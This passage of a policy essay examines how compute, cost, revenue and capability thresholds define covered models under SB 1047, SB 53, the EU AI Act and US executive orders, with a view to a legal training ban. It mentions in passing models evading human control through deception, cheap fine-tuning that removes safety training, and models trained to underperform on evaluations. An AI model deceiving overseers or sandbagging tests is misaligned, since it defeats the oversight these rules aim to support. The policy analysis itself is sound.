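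A rising threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the threshold would have risen, so SB 1047 would still have covered them. But because algorithms are improving, a model trained with 10^26 operations five years from now will probably be far more capable than one trained with 10^26 today, and the bill would have stopped covering it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated this problem and wrote that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold itself if such models became cheap and also proved capable of causing critical harm.

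### Whose price, and whose estimate?

SB 1047 did not define an average market price. Cloud companies charge much less per hour for a three-year commitment than for a single day, and large customers negotiate discounts that outsiders never see. Google rents out the AI chips it designs, so those have a market price, but a company that designs chips only for its own use would have had to choose a comparable chip, and that choice could have changed the calculated cost by a factor of two.

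*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) finds that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to count or how to report them. It identifies only two public sets of guidelines, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Under the "reasonably assessed" standard, a court could reject a developer's cost estimate if it had no basis. But reasonable estimates for the same run may fall on both sides of $100 million, so two honest developers could reach opposite conclusions. A regulator could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing an official price per operation every three months.

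Cost also set the maximum fines under SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, says that developers whose violations caused or threatened serious harm could have faced penalties of up to 10 per cent of the compute cost, and 30 per cent for repeat offences. For the $139 million run, the maximums would be about $14 million and $42 million. A 10 per cent fine would be useless in a training ban, since a company that wanted a forbidden model badly enough would pay it.

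### The fine-tuned copies that fell through

SB 1047 had a further category, the "covered model derivative", for copies and modified versions of a covered model. Developers owed several duties for derivatives too. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At $2 an hour on H100s, $10 million buys about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which gives the following result:

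| Compute used to fine-tune a covered model | Status of the fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|
| Up to 7.2 × 10^24 | Neither a derivative nor a covered model |
| From there up to 3 × 10^25 | Derivative |
| 3 × 10^25 or more | New covered model |

Nearly all fine-tuning belongs in the top row. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a statement by OpenAI that its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model with 500 billion parameters, that takes

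6 × 500 billion × 200,000 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

which is less than a dollar's worth of computing. Fine-tuning can strip out a model's safety training, and doing so is cheap, so the copies that most needed a rule were the ones most likely to escape the definition.

The dollar condition created the gap. In June 2024 the derivative clause had no such condition, so any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative. The later change looks like a drafting slip, because it would make more sense for a cheaply modified copy to remain a derivative and for expensive modifications to create a new model. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, misread the clause as requiring at least 3 × 10^25 operations, when the bill set that figure as a maximum.

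The original developer would still have had some responsibility for these copies. Its testing procedure had to address the risks of later modifications, and a prosecutor could have argued that the original model "materially enabled" whatever a modified copy did. A copy "combined with other software" was a derivative regardless of cost, and a court might have applied that rule to a fine-tuned copy running inside an app. A training ban that allows small corrections to existing models should do so deliberately and set the limit in operations, since a dollar limit permits more training every year.

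### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using size and cost at all. He warned that a law covering only "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

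The warning about smaller models has held up fairly well, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. But those are general models from a leading company, and few people would call them small or specialised. For a specialised model, such as one that designs proteins, a separate and much lower threshold like the one in Biden's executive order makes more sense than dropping thresholds. Without any threshold, a state would have to assess every model or wait for harm. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to critics including Newsom, defends thresholds as a sensible first step for finding models that deserve more scrutiny, and argues that rules without them would probably be too burdensome to be practical and would hurt start-ups.

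SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the same compute threshold, so it does no more to address small, specialised models than SB 1047 would have.

### From the cost of a model to the income of a company

The experts whom Newsom convened after the veto considered monetary cost "difficult to calibrate across different developers", which fairly describes the problem with SB 1047's clause. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a revenue test instead. A developer would count as large only if it had annual revenues above $100 million and a model above the compute threshold. The figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published the same month, and was again meant to spare start-ups.

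By September the figure had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. The September version also introduced the law's two tiers of duties.

New York's lawmakers made the same switch in March 2026. The cost test they dropped from the RAISE Act was also set at $100 million, according to the Center for Data Innovation. None of the three state laws on frontier models now has a cost test.

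A revenue threshold protects start-ups better than a cost threshold does. A young company can raise a billion dollars from investors and spend much of it on one training run while earning almost nothing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in such companies, complains in *What Counts as an AI Startup* that thresholds based on compute and training cost still risk catching them. Revenue is also easier to establish, because accountants already audit it and nobody has to estimate the average price of renting a chip.

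SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, which can be out of date for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $100 million to about $1 billion during 2024, so its total for that year was probably below $500 million. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would probably have counted as small for the whole year, even though it was one of the world's leading AI developers.

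The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. This would have mattered for xAI. Its own revenue was probably well below the $500 million threshold when it trained Grok-3, but Musk also controlled the social network X, which earned far more than that.

*More on SB 53*, a critical commentary from the time of the debate, points out that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a small company trains it. It also objects that the law counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them that trained its own frontier model would take on the heavier duties, though few are likely to try. A sharp revenue cutoff can also discourage a company from growing past it, or encourage a large firm to buy models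 from a smaller one that is exempt from the heavier rules.

These criticisms are correct about risk, but the revenue test is meant to identify companies that can afford the paperwork. California's legislature more or less conceded the point about risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

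### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House's science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, want to go further and regulate mainly the company. One of their arguments is that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, performed better the longer it worked on a question, and this extra computation happens after training. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

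Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a company's algorithmic secrets, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

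Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer it only as an illustration, and lawmakers could choose a different sum or count only spending on compute. They expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do.

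A spending test also has definitional problems. The sample clause counts work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company that buys chips for both training and customer service would have to divide their cost between the two. How it does so matters less for a company that spends $10 billion, which would exceed the threshold under any accounting method, than for one that spends $1.1 billion. The test could also miss an efficient developer with a modest budget, though such a developer seems less likely than a giant company to produce a dangerous model.

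The argument is persuasive for a law about safety practices, and SB 53 already partly follows it. SB 53 uses a compute threshold to determine which developers it covers, but many of its duties concern the company's conduct, such as how it secures its weights and manages the risks of using its own models.

A revenue threshold is much less useful for a training ban, which still has to define the runs it forbids. If the ban applied only to companies above a certain revenue, a smaller company could carry out the forbidden run. Banning all training by large companies would also forbid tiny models that raise no concern.

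### Cost and revenue in a training ban

| Test | SB 1047's cost test | SB 53's revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know in advance | Only if the cost is far from $100 million | Yes, but the answer can change every January |
| Applies before the run ends | Yes, using prices on the first day | Yes |
| Outsiders can check | Only with an agreed price | Yes, from audited accounts |
| Resists splitting and relabelling | No, since smaller runs also cost less | Partly, because affiliates count |
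| Developers cannot exempt themselves | No, they assess the cost | Yes |

The revenue test does better, but would probably weaken a ban more. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. That is enough to rent the computing for about twenty runs of 10^26 operations at $139 million each. A ban with a revenue condition would let such a company train any model. Established developers would also have a reason to finance independent newcomers, since a minority investor doesn't normally control a company and so would not be its affiliate.

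A smaller problem is that a training run could become illegal partway through, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company with revenue of $450 million in 2026 could lawfully start a long run in November 2027. If it earned $600 million in 2027, continuing that run would become illegal on January 1, 2028.

A cost condition would undermine a ban more gradually, by permitting larger runs as computing got cheaper. It could also make a lower compute threshold ineffective. If Congress banned training above 10^25 operations but kept the $100 million condition, the ban would cover only runs above about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, assuming H100s at $2 an hour.

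Governments might also want to train forbidden models. SB 1047 defined a "person" to include only nongovernmental bodies, which would have left out state laboratories. A revenue test could miss them as well, because a publicly funded laboratory may sell nothing. SB 1047 did handle subsidies to private companies well, because a developer given free computers by a government would still have had to value them at the market price. A ban should name public bodies and apply the same compute limit to them.

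In a ban, a spending threshold would probably be most useful for deciding whom to inspect. The compute limit would apply to everyone, while any organisation that spent more than a set sum on AI computing, or planned to, would have to open its records. Including planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, would cover new companies before they earned anything.

Spending is also evidence of how much compute a company used. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that large-scale pre-training needs so much scarce hardware and energy that regulators can track those resources to see which companies are scaling up. If a company paid a cloud provider $300 million in a year at $2 per chip-hour, it rented 150 million chip-hours. On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. If the company reported only 9 × 10^25, an inspector would know to ask about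 the rest. A company that spent $20 million at that price, and had no other machines, could not have reached 10^26 on H100s even at their full 8-bit speed.

This works less well when a developer owns its chips, because it pays for them once and may use them for years. Inspectors would then have to combine purchase records with electricity bills. If a government lent the machines and paid for the power, there might be no bills to find, and inspectors would need the machines' logs.

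## How can a model be covered below the line or excused above it?

Of the four instruments, only the AI Act lets officials excuse an individual model above the compute threshold or designate one below it. SB 53 has neither route, and it defines a frontier model as one above 10^26 operations, regardless of how dangerous the model is. Executive Order 14110 and the early drafts of SB 1047 set a numerical threshold and also described capabilities in words. An American order from June 2026 has no public numerical threshold.

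### Three ways into the European class

The AI Act's legal category is "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that at least match the most advanced models, and compute is only evidence of them. In the text of Article 51 on the European Commission's website, a model joins the systemic-risk class if any one of these conditions holds:

- It has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks.
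- Its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that it has such capabilities.
- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The capability condition has no compute minimum. Under a literal reading, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best in the world would belong to the class without any official decision, and its provider would have to notify the Commission. But the Act names no benchmark or passing score, so the provider could easily conclude that it had nothing to report. The Commission's research service, the JRC, coordinated a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to develop practical methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks (JRC, 2025). Their work informed the Commission's guidelines, but the only figure in Article 51 is still 10^25 FLOP.

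The category also changes as models improve. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023, but a new model with the same abilities would now be far behind the best. If training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act would still presume that it was at the frontier, and its provider would have to argue otherwise to be excused.

### Contesting the presumption

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. The provider submits its arguments with its notification, which may be due before training ends. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and must show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of "its specific characteristics", presents no systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof, so if it cannot demonstrate this, the Commission rejects the arguments and the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

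The presumption is about capability and the rebuttal is about risk, but the two are closely linked. The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, covers only risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A provider should therefore succeed if it shows that its model is well behind the most capable ones. Its case is much weaker if it admits that the model is highly capable but argues that safeguards make it safe, because accepting that argument would release the provider from the duties to test and maintain those safeguards.

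Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. Since the presumption applies as soon as training passes 10^25 FLOP, a cautious provider would comply while it waits. If the Commission rules against the provider, it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but Article 52 gives it no right to ask the Commission again.

The EU has used this procedure before, and some companies have won. The Digital Markets Act of 2022, a competition law for the largest online platforms, presumes that a big company's service is a "gatekeeper" if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union. The company may rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", wording almost the same as the AI Act's. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and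 Samsung's web browser, all of which were above the thresholds. It rejected arguments from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2024. But these companies were arguing about services with years of usage data, and the Commission had 45 working days to decide, whereas an AI provider may have to describe the characteristics of a model it hasn't finished making.

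The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model is not general-purpose. The definition quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. A weather-forecasting model would fall outside that definition even at 10^26 FLOP, so its developer would have no presumption to rebut.

### Designation below the threshold

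The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The alerts mentioned in Article 52 concern a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to Recital 113, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, the Commission can also designate a model that already met the conditions but whose provider never notified it. The designation then only confirms the model's existing status.

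If a model does not meet the conditions, the Commission must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII. The table below lists them as they appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* and adds a column on whether anyone could know the answer before training.

| Annex XIII criterion | Known before training? |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Yes |
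| Quality or size of the data set | Mostly |
| Training compute, or its estimated cost, time or energy use | Yes |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Yes |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | No, only forecasts |
| Impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered EU business users | No |
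| Number of registered end-users | No |

The annex gives no weights and no minimum score, so it would not have settled whether to designate DeepSeek-R1 if the rules had applied when the model was released in January 2025. Its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. But it had 671 billion parameters, more than Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek had trained its base model on nearly as many tokens. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Most of the criteria favoured designation, but an official could have objected that the model used only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which is why its compute was so low.

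Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact", so the Commission can also designate a fairly ordinary model because a great many people use it. This criterion makes sense for a law about products on a market, but it has no use in a training ban because a model has no users before it is trained.

A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons", and even then the Commission "may" reassess but does not have to. Providers will often have a new reason because the standard is relative, and several competitors may have released better models in those six months.

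As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of the Commission designating a model below the threshold or excusing one above it. An accepted rebuttal would be hard to spot, because Article 52 requires a public list of the models in the class, subject to trade secrets, but not an announcement when the Commission accepts one. The system is also very new. Enforcement began in August, and the Commission reported shortly before then that the scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting.

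### Biden's definition and its stand-in

Executive Order 14110 had a capability definition and a compute threshold, and the threshold did nearly all the work. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" strong performance at seriously dangerous tasks. It gave three examples:

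1. making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically
3. evading human control through deception or obfuscation

A model that could help make a weapon met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

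No company could apply that definition to a model it had not yet trained, so the order addressed companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models and used interim compute thresholds to determine who had to report. A company did not have to report a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it was very good at hacking, but had to report a weak model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and had no procedure for objecting. The Commerce Department could have replaced the thresholds for everyone, but the order gave it no way to designate an individual model.

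The minimum of tens of billions of parameters made little difference beside the compute threshold, because a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 2,000 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, well over a hundred times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. The minimum would have mattered a good deal if officials had ever relied on the capability definition alone. Developers often distil large models into small ones, and a dangerous model with 8 billion parameters would have been outside the definition.

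### The clause that SB 1047 lost

SB 1047 originally covered some models below 10^26 operations. The March 2024 version covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations or that could "reasonably be expected to have similar performance capabilities" on commonly used benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Legislators removed the performance criterion in June 2024, in the same amendments that added the $100 million cost test.

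By then the clause compared a model with what 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024, and the date mattered a great deal. Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance threefold each year. The amount that matches a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations is then

equivalent compute after t years = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

This comes to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. In 2026, the clause would have reached roughly the European threshold without an amendment, and it would probably have covered the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26. If the clause had instead used a current model trained with 10^26 as the comparison, that model would have improved every year too, and the clause would have caught only developers more efficient than the rest of the industry.

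Drafters seem to have had trouble with the date. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded in April 2024 that the bill's author had agreed to delete the words "in 2024", which earlier amendments had left in the definition by mistake. But 2024 was still the year of comparison just before the June amendments. More fundamentally, developers would have had to compare their plans with a 2024 model that nobody had built, since the first model known to exceed 10^26 operations came out in February 2025.

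Under the March version, a developer could also avoid most of the bill's safeguards for a model above the threshold. To qualify, it had to make a "positive safety determination" before training, meaning it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone to create weapons capable of mass casualties, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. If the determination was a good-faith mistake, the developer still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model.

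A developer that could not make the determination had to put safeguards in place, and could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This is the closest any version of the four instruments came to a training ban. But the developer itself judged both the risk and whether it was exempt. The threat of perjury deters developers from lying, but not from being sincerely too optimistic, and the good-faith rule works only if stopping a model after training is soon enough. The final bill contained neither the exemption nor the bar on starting to train.

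### A threshold that nobody may read

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, relies on designation alone. Its Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, then determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

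The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The agencies had until 1 August to settle the definition. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is classified, and the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

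People briefed at the White House told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source later summed up the definition for Axios as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". A person familiar with the briefing described the definition in much the same way in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies had to rely partly on memory because the White House did not let them photograph or scan the document.

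CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. More than a month later, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers.

Developers can decline to join the framework, but they cannot refuse to have the NSA assess their models. The agency may or may not tell them the result, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The article quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who objected that "being labeled" a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". The government can also restrict particular models without any threshold. On 12 June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration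 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The centre, a left-leaning think tank and harsh critic of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer who knows the test can train a model to do badly on it, and a detailed test of hacking ability might help hackers. But the criteria for who has to take the test can still be public. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the red-team benchmarks classified and publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they are under review.

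If the framework were used to define a crime, it would fail almost all of the five tests. Developers could not know the limit in advance unless officials revealed it, and outsiders could not check anything. The reported exclusion of open models would also let a developer exempt itself by promising to publish the weights, even though published weights are the hardest to recall.

Secret evidence is less unusual as the basis for an order to a particular company, but its use has limits there too. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before taking its property. The government did not have to reveal the classified evidence.

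### Similar to what?

American drug law has included a prohibition based on similarity since 1986. Chemists had been slightly altering controlled drugs and selling the new versions before they were added to the list of controlled substances. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. Most courts read it as covering a substance that has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to a listed drug's and that has, or is claimed to have, a substantially similar effect. If the seller intends people to consume the substance, the law treats it like a drug in the strictest category.

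Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", a type of synthetic stimulant, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. He labelled them as not for human consumption but compared their effects to those of cocaine and crystal meth. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could do so by showing either that he knew the law controlled the substance, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue of a controlled substance, even if he had never heard of the law. McFadden had argued that the federal analogue law would be too vague without this requirement. The Court did not strike the law down, and said that requiring knowledge reduces such problems.

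Courts have mostly tolerated a drug law whose central phrase is "substantially similar", which could reassure a supporter of a "similar capability" clause. But in 1992 a federal judge in Colorado threw out charges over a drug called AET because chemists could not agree whether it was similar enough to a listed drug.

The comparison with drug law is less encouraging for a law about training. A laboratory can determine the structure of a substance that a dealer already has, but a developer about to start training has only a plan. Under the reasoning in *McFadden*, a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew the features that made the model similar to a forbidden one, and before training those features are only predictions. Prosecutors could probably win only where internal documents forecast a certain level of performance, so the clause would punish companies that write forecasts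 down. The problem was milder in SB 1047's version, because a developer who guessed wrong would have faced safety duties rather than prison.

Drug law has since moved towards more exact definitions. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration controlled a family of fentanyl-like substances, defined by a list of specific changes to the fentanyl molecule, and Congress made the control permanent in 2025. A chemist can check the list before making anything. An AI law could similarly forbid further training of any model whose weights descend from a named model. Such a law would miss models trained from scratch, but developers would know in advance whether it applied.

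### Proving weakness before training

A rebuttal requires evidence that a model is not very capable. Before training, the only evidence available is a forecast. Tests can provide evidence once the model exists, although a developer who wants a low score could train the model to underperform.

Some forecasts are quite good. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth. But OpenAI also reported a task on which models had done steadily worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 did very well. A regulator worried about rare and dangerous abilities would care most about such surprises.

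The standard of proof makes it even harder for a developer to get an exception. If the possible harm is great enough, even a tiny chance of danger justifies forbidding a run. A developer seeking an exception would have to show that the chance is smaller still, and no existing forecasting method can do that for a general model near the frontier. If the regulator bore the burden instead, it could hardly ever prove that an untrained model would be dangerous, so the ban would stop almost nothing.

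The claim is also odd, because a company that plans to spend $100 million on computing does not usually expect a weak model. The believable exceptions are narrow models, such as those for weather or materials science. A ban could handle these better with a separate licence based on the training data, which inspectors can examine before the run. "Narrow" would still need a stricter test than the AI Act's "significant generality", or developers would describe general models as specialised.

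Drafters would also have to be careful with the word "presumed". In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their actions. The jury could have taken this to mean that the defendant had to disprove intent, an element of the crime. A statute that made it a crime to train a dangerous model, and presumed danger above 10^26 operations, would face the same objection. It would be safer to make it a crime to exceed 10^26 operations without a licence, because then nothing has to be presumed. A ban could still borrow from the European model, in which an official decides on the exception and the duties apply in the meantime. The equivalent rule in a ban is that the run cannot start until the regulator has agreed.

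### Designation as an order to stop

A ban based only on a numerical threshold would avoid most of these difficulties, but it would miss distilled or very efficiently trained models below the threshold, however dangerous, and would give officials no power to act if they learned of one. Anyone who thinks that one dangerous model could be catastrophic therefore has a strong reason to keep some way of covering models below the threshold.

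Designation can do this if it applies only to conduct after it takes effect. Drug law again has a useful procedure, temporary scheduling. When a new drug poses an imminent hazard, the government publishes a notice that it intends to control the drug, waits at least 30 days, and can then ban it for two years, extendable by one. The order doesn't criminalize sales made before it takes effect. Because it names the drug, sellers don't have to judge whether the drug is similar to another one.

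A regulator could do the same with a training project by naming the project, or a family of weights, and ordering the developer to stop further training. Only disobeying the order would be a crime. Officials could then use vague criteria like those in Annex XIII, including forecasts and intermediate test results, because the criteria would guide their decision rather than define an offence. Thirty days is a long time in a training run, so the order would have to take effect at once, with a quick hearing afterwards and an expiry date. The Commission's six-month wait for reassessment would be too long for a company with thousands of idle chips.

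An official who can stop any project by name could abuse that power to punish a disliked company or protect a favoured one, and the dispute over Anthropic's export controls shows how quickly people suspect this. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help. It would also help to set a minimum size, perhaps a hundredth of the main limit, below which the regulator could not issue orders, though very efficient training could eventually make even that minimum too high.

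An order can also cover only the projects that officials know about. A developer working in secret below the main limit would break no law until somebody found the project, and by then the weights might be finished. The regulator would therefore need the power to order the developer not only to stop training but also not to run, copy or transfer the weights. Developers would also have to report training runs well below the limit, or the regulator would seldom learn of a project in time to designate it.

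## When does coverage begin, and who is left out?

A training ban must apply before a run ends if regulators are to use it to stop that run. All four instruments impose some duties on developers who have planned or begun training, though these duties start at different points.

### Before, during and after training

Executive Order 14110 applied earliest in the development process. Its text on govinfo required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, including reports on "ongoing or planned activities". A company could therefore owe a report before it had bought any chips. The interim threshold did not fit this requirement well, because it applied to a model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. On a strict reading, a company with only a plan had no such model and nothing to report. A court would probably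 have rejected that reading, since it makes the words about planned activities pointless. But American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a ban should avoid this ambiguity.

SB 1047 would have applied a little later. Under AGORA's copy of the bill, a developer would have had to put its safeguards in place "before beginning to initially train a covered model". Further duties would have applied before the developer used the model for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, so they would have covered internal use as well as release.

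SB 53 applies from the start of training. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. A company that has a plan and the chips is not a frontier developer until it starts training. The law doesn't define starting, and developers usually do many small experimental runs before the main one, so they could argue about which run counts as the start.

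SB 53 also has a gap during training. The developer is covered from the first day, but its model becomes a frontier model only when its total training compute passes 10^26 operations. Every definition of a critical safety incident involves a frontier model, so if a company lost control of its first large model after 6 × 10^25 operations and somebody was hurt, the law would arguably not require a report. OpenAI's proposal to cover models still in training would close this gap.

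The AI Act's trigger depends on what the provider knows. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". In its guidelines, the Commission notes that companies allocate computing resources in advance, and it expects a provider to estimate the model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts. This makes it difficult for developers to claim that they didn't know until the last moment. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin. If it doesn't, the provider must keep monitoring actual and expected compute use, and notify the Commission once the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold.

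A provider that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a start-up with almost no sales, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

Two weeks is a reasonable time to fill in a form, but a training run can go far past the European threshold in that time. A computing cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, working at 40 per cent utilisation, performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. It would pass the threshold in three days and could add another 4.8 × 10^25 operations in the following two weeks. The provider also doesn't have to wait for an answer after giving notice. A ban could keep the Commission's method for deciding what a developer should have known, but it would have to require the notice, and a reply, before training begins.

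### Evidence of intent

Enforcing a rule that depends on intent requires a way to prove that intent. Four kinds of record would help an inspector, some more than others.

A compute budget shows how much money the company approved for a run. It is good evidence of a mismatch when a developer claims to be planning 3 × 10^25 operations but has set aside money for 3 × 10^26. It is much weaker evidence close to the limit. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 9 × 10^25 operations costs about $125 million and one of 10^26 costs about $139 million, so a careful manager might approve the larger sum for the smaller run.

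Chip reservations have the same weakness. On the cluster described above, the smaller run takes 26 days and the larger one takes 29. A sensible developer would reserve a few extra days because large runs are often interrupted. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B.

The run's configuration is better evidence. It sets the size of the model, the amount of data in each batch and the number of batches, and an inspector can use the usual formula to calculate the planned total compute from these figures. The configuration also includes a schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the parameters. Many developers reduce this rate along a curve that comes close to zero at the planned end of the run. If the rate is still high where the developer claims the run will end, the real plan was probably longer. But some developers hold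 the rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a final phase that they can start at any time, so their configuration may not show when they intend to stop.

Checkpoints are copies of the model that the training program saves at intervals so that training can resume after a crash. An inspector can use them to work out how far a run has gone and whether it continued after its supposed end. Saving them doesn't prove that a developer intends to continue the run, because every serious developer does it.

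Intent can also be conditional, as when a company plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations unless the results look promising. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who intended to kill the driver only if necessary still had the "intent" that the federal carjacking law required. A court might likewise find intent in a written plan to exceed a compute limit if the model did well. Intent would be much harder to prove if the company had merely kept the option open.

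### A run that grows past the limit

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

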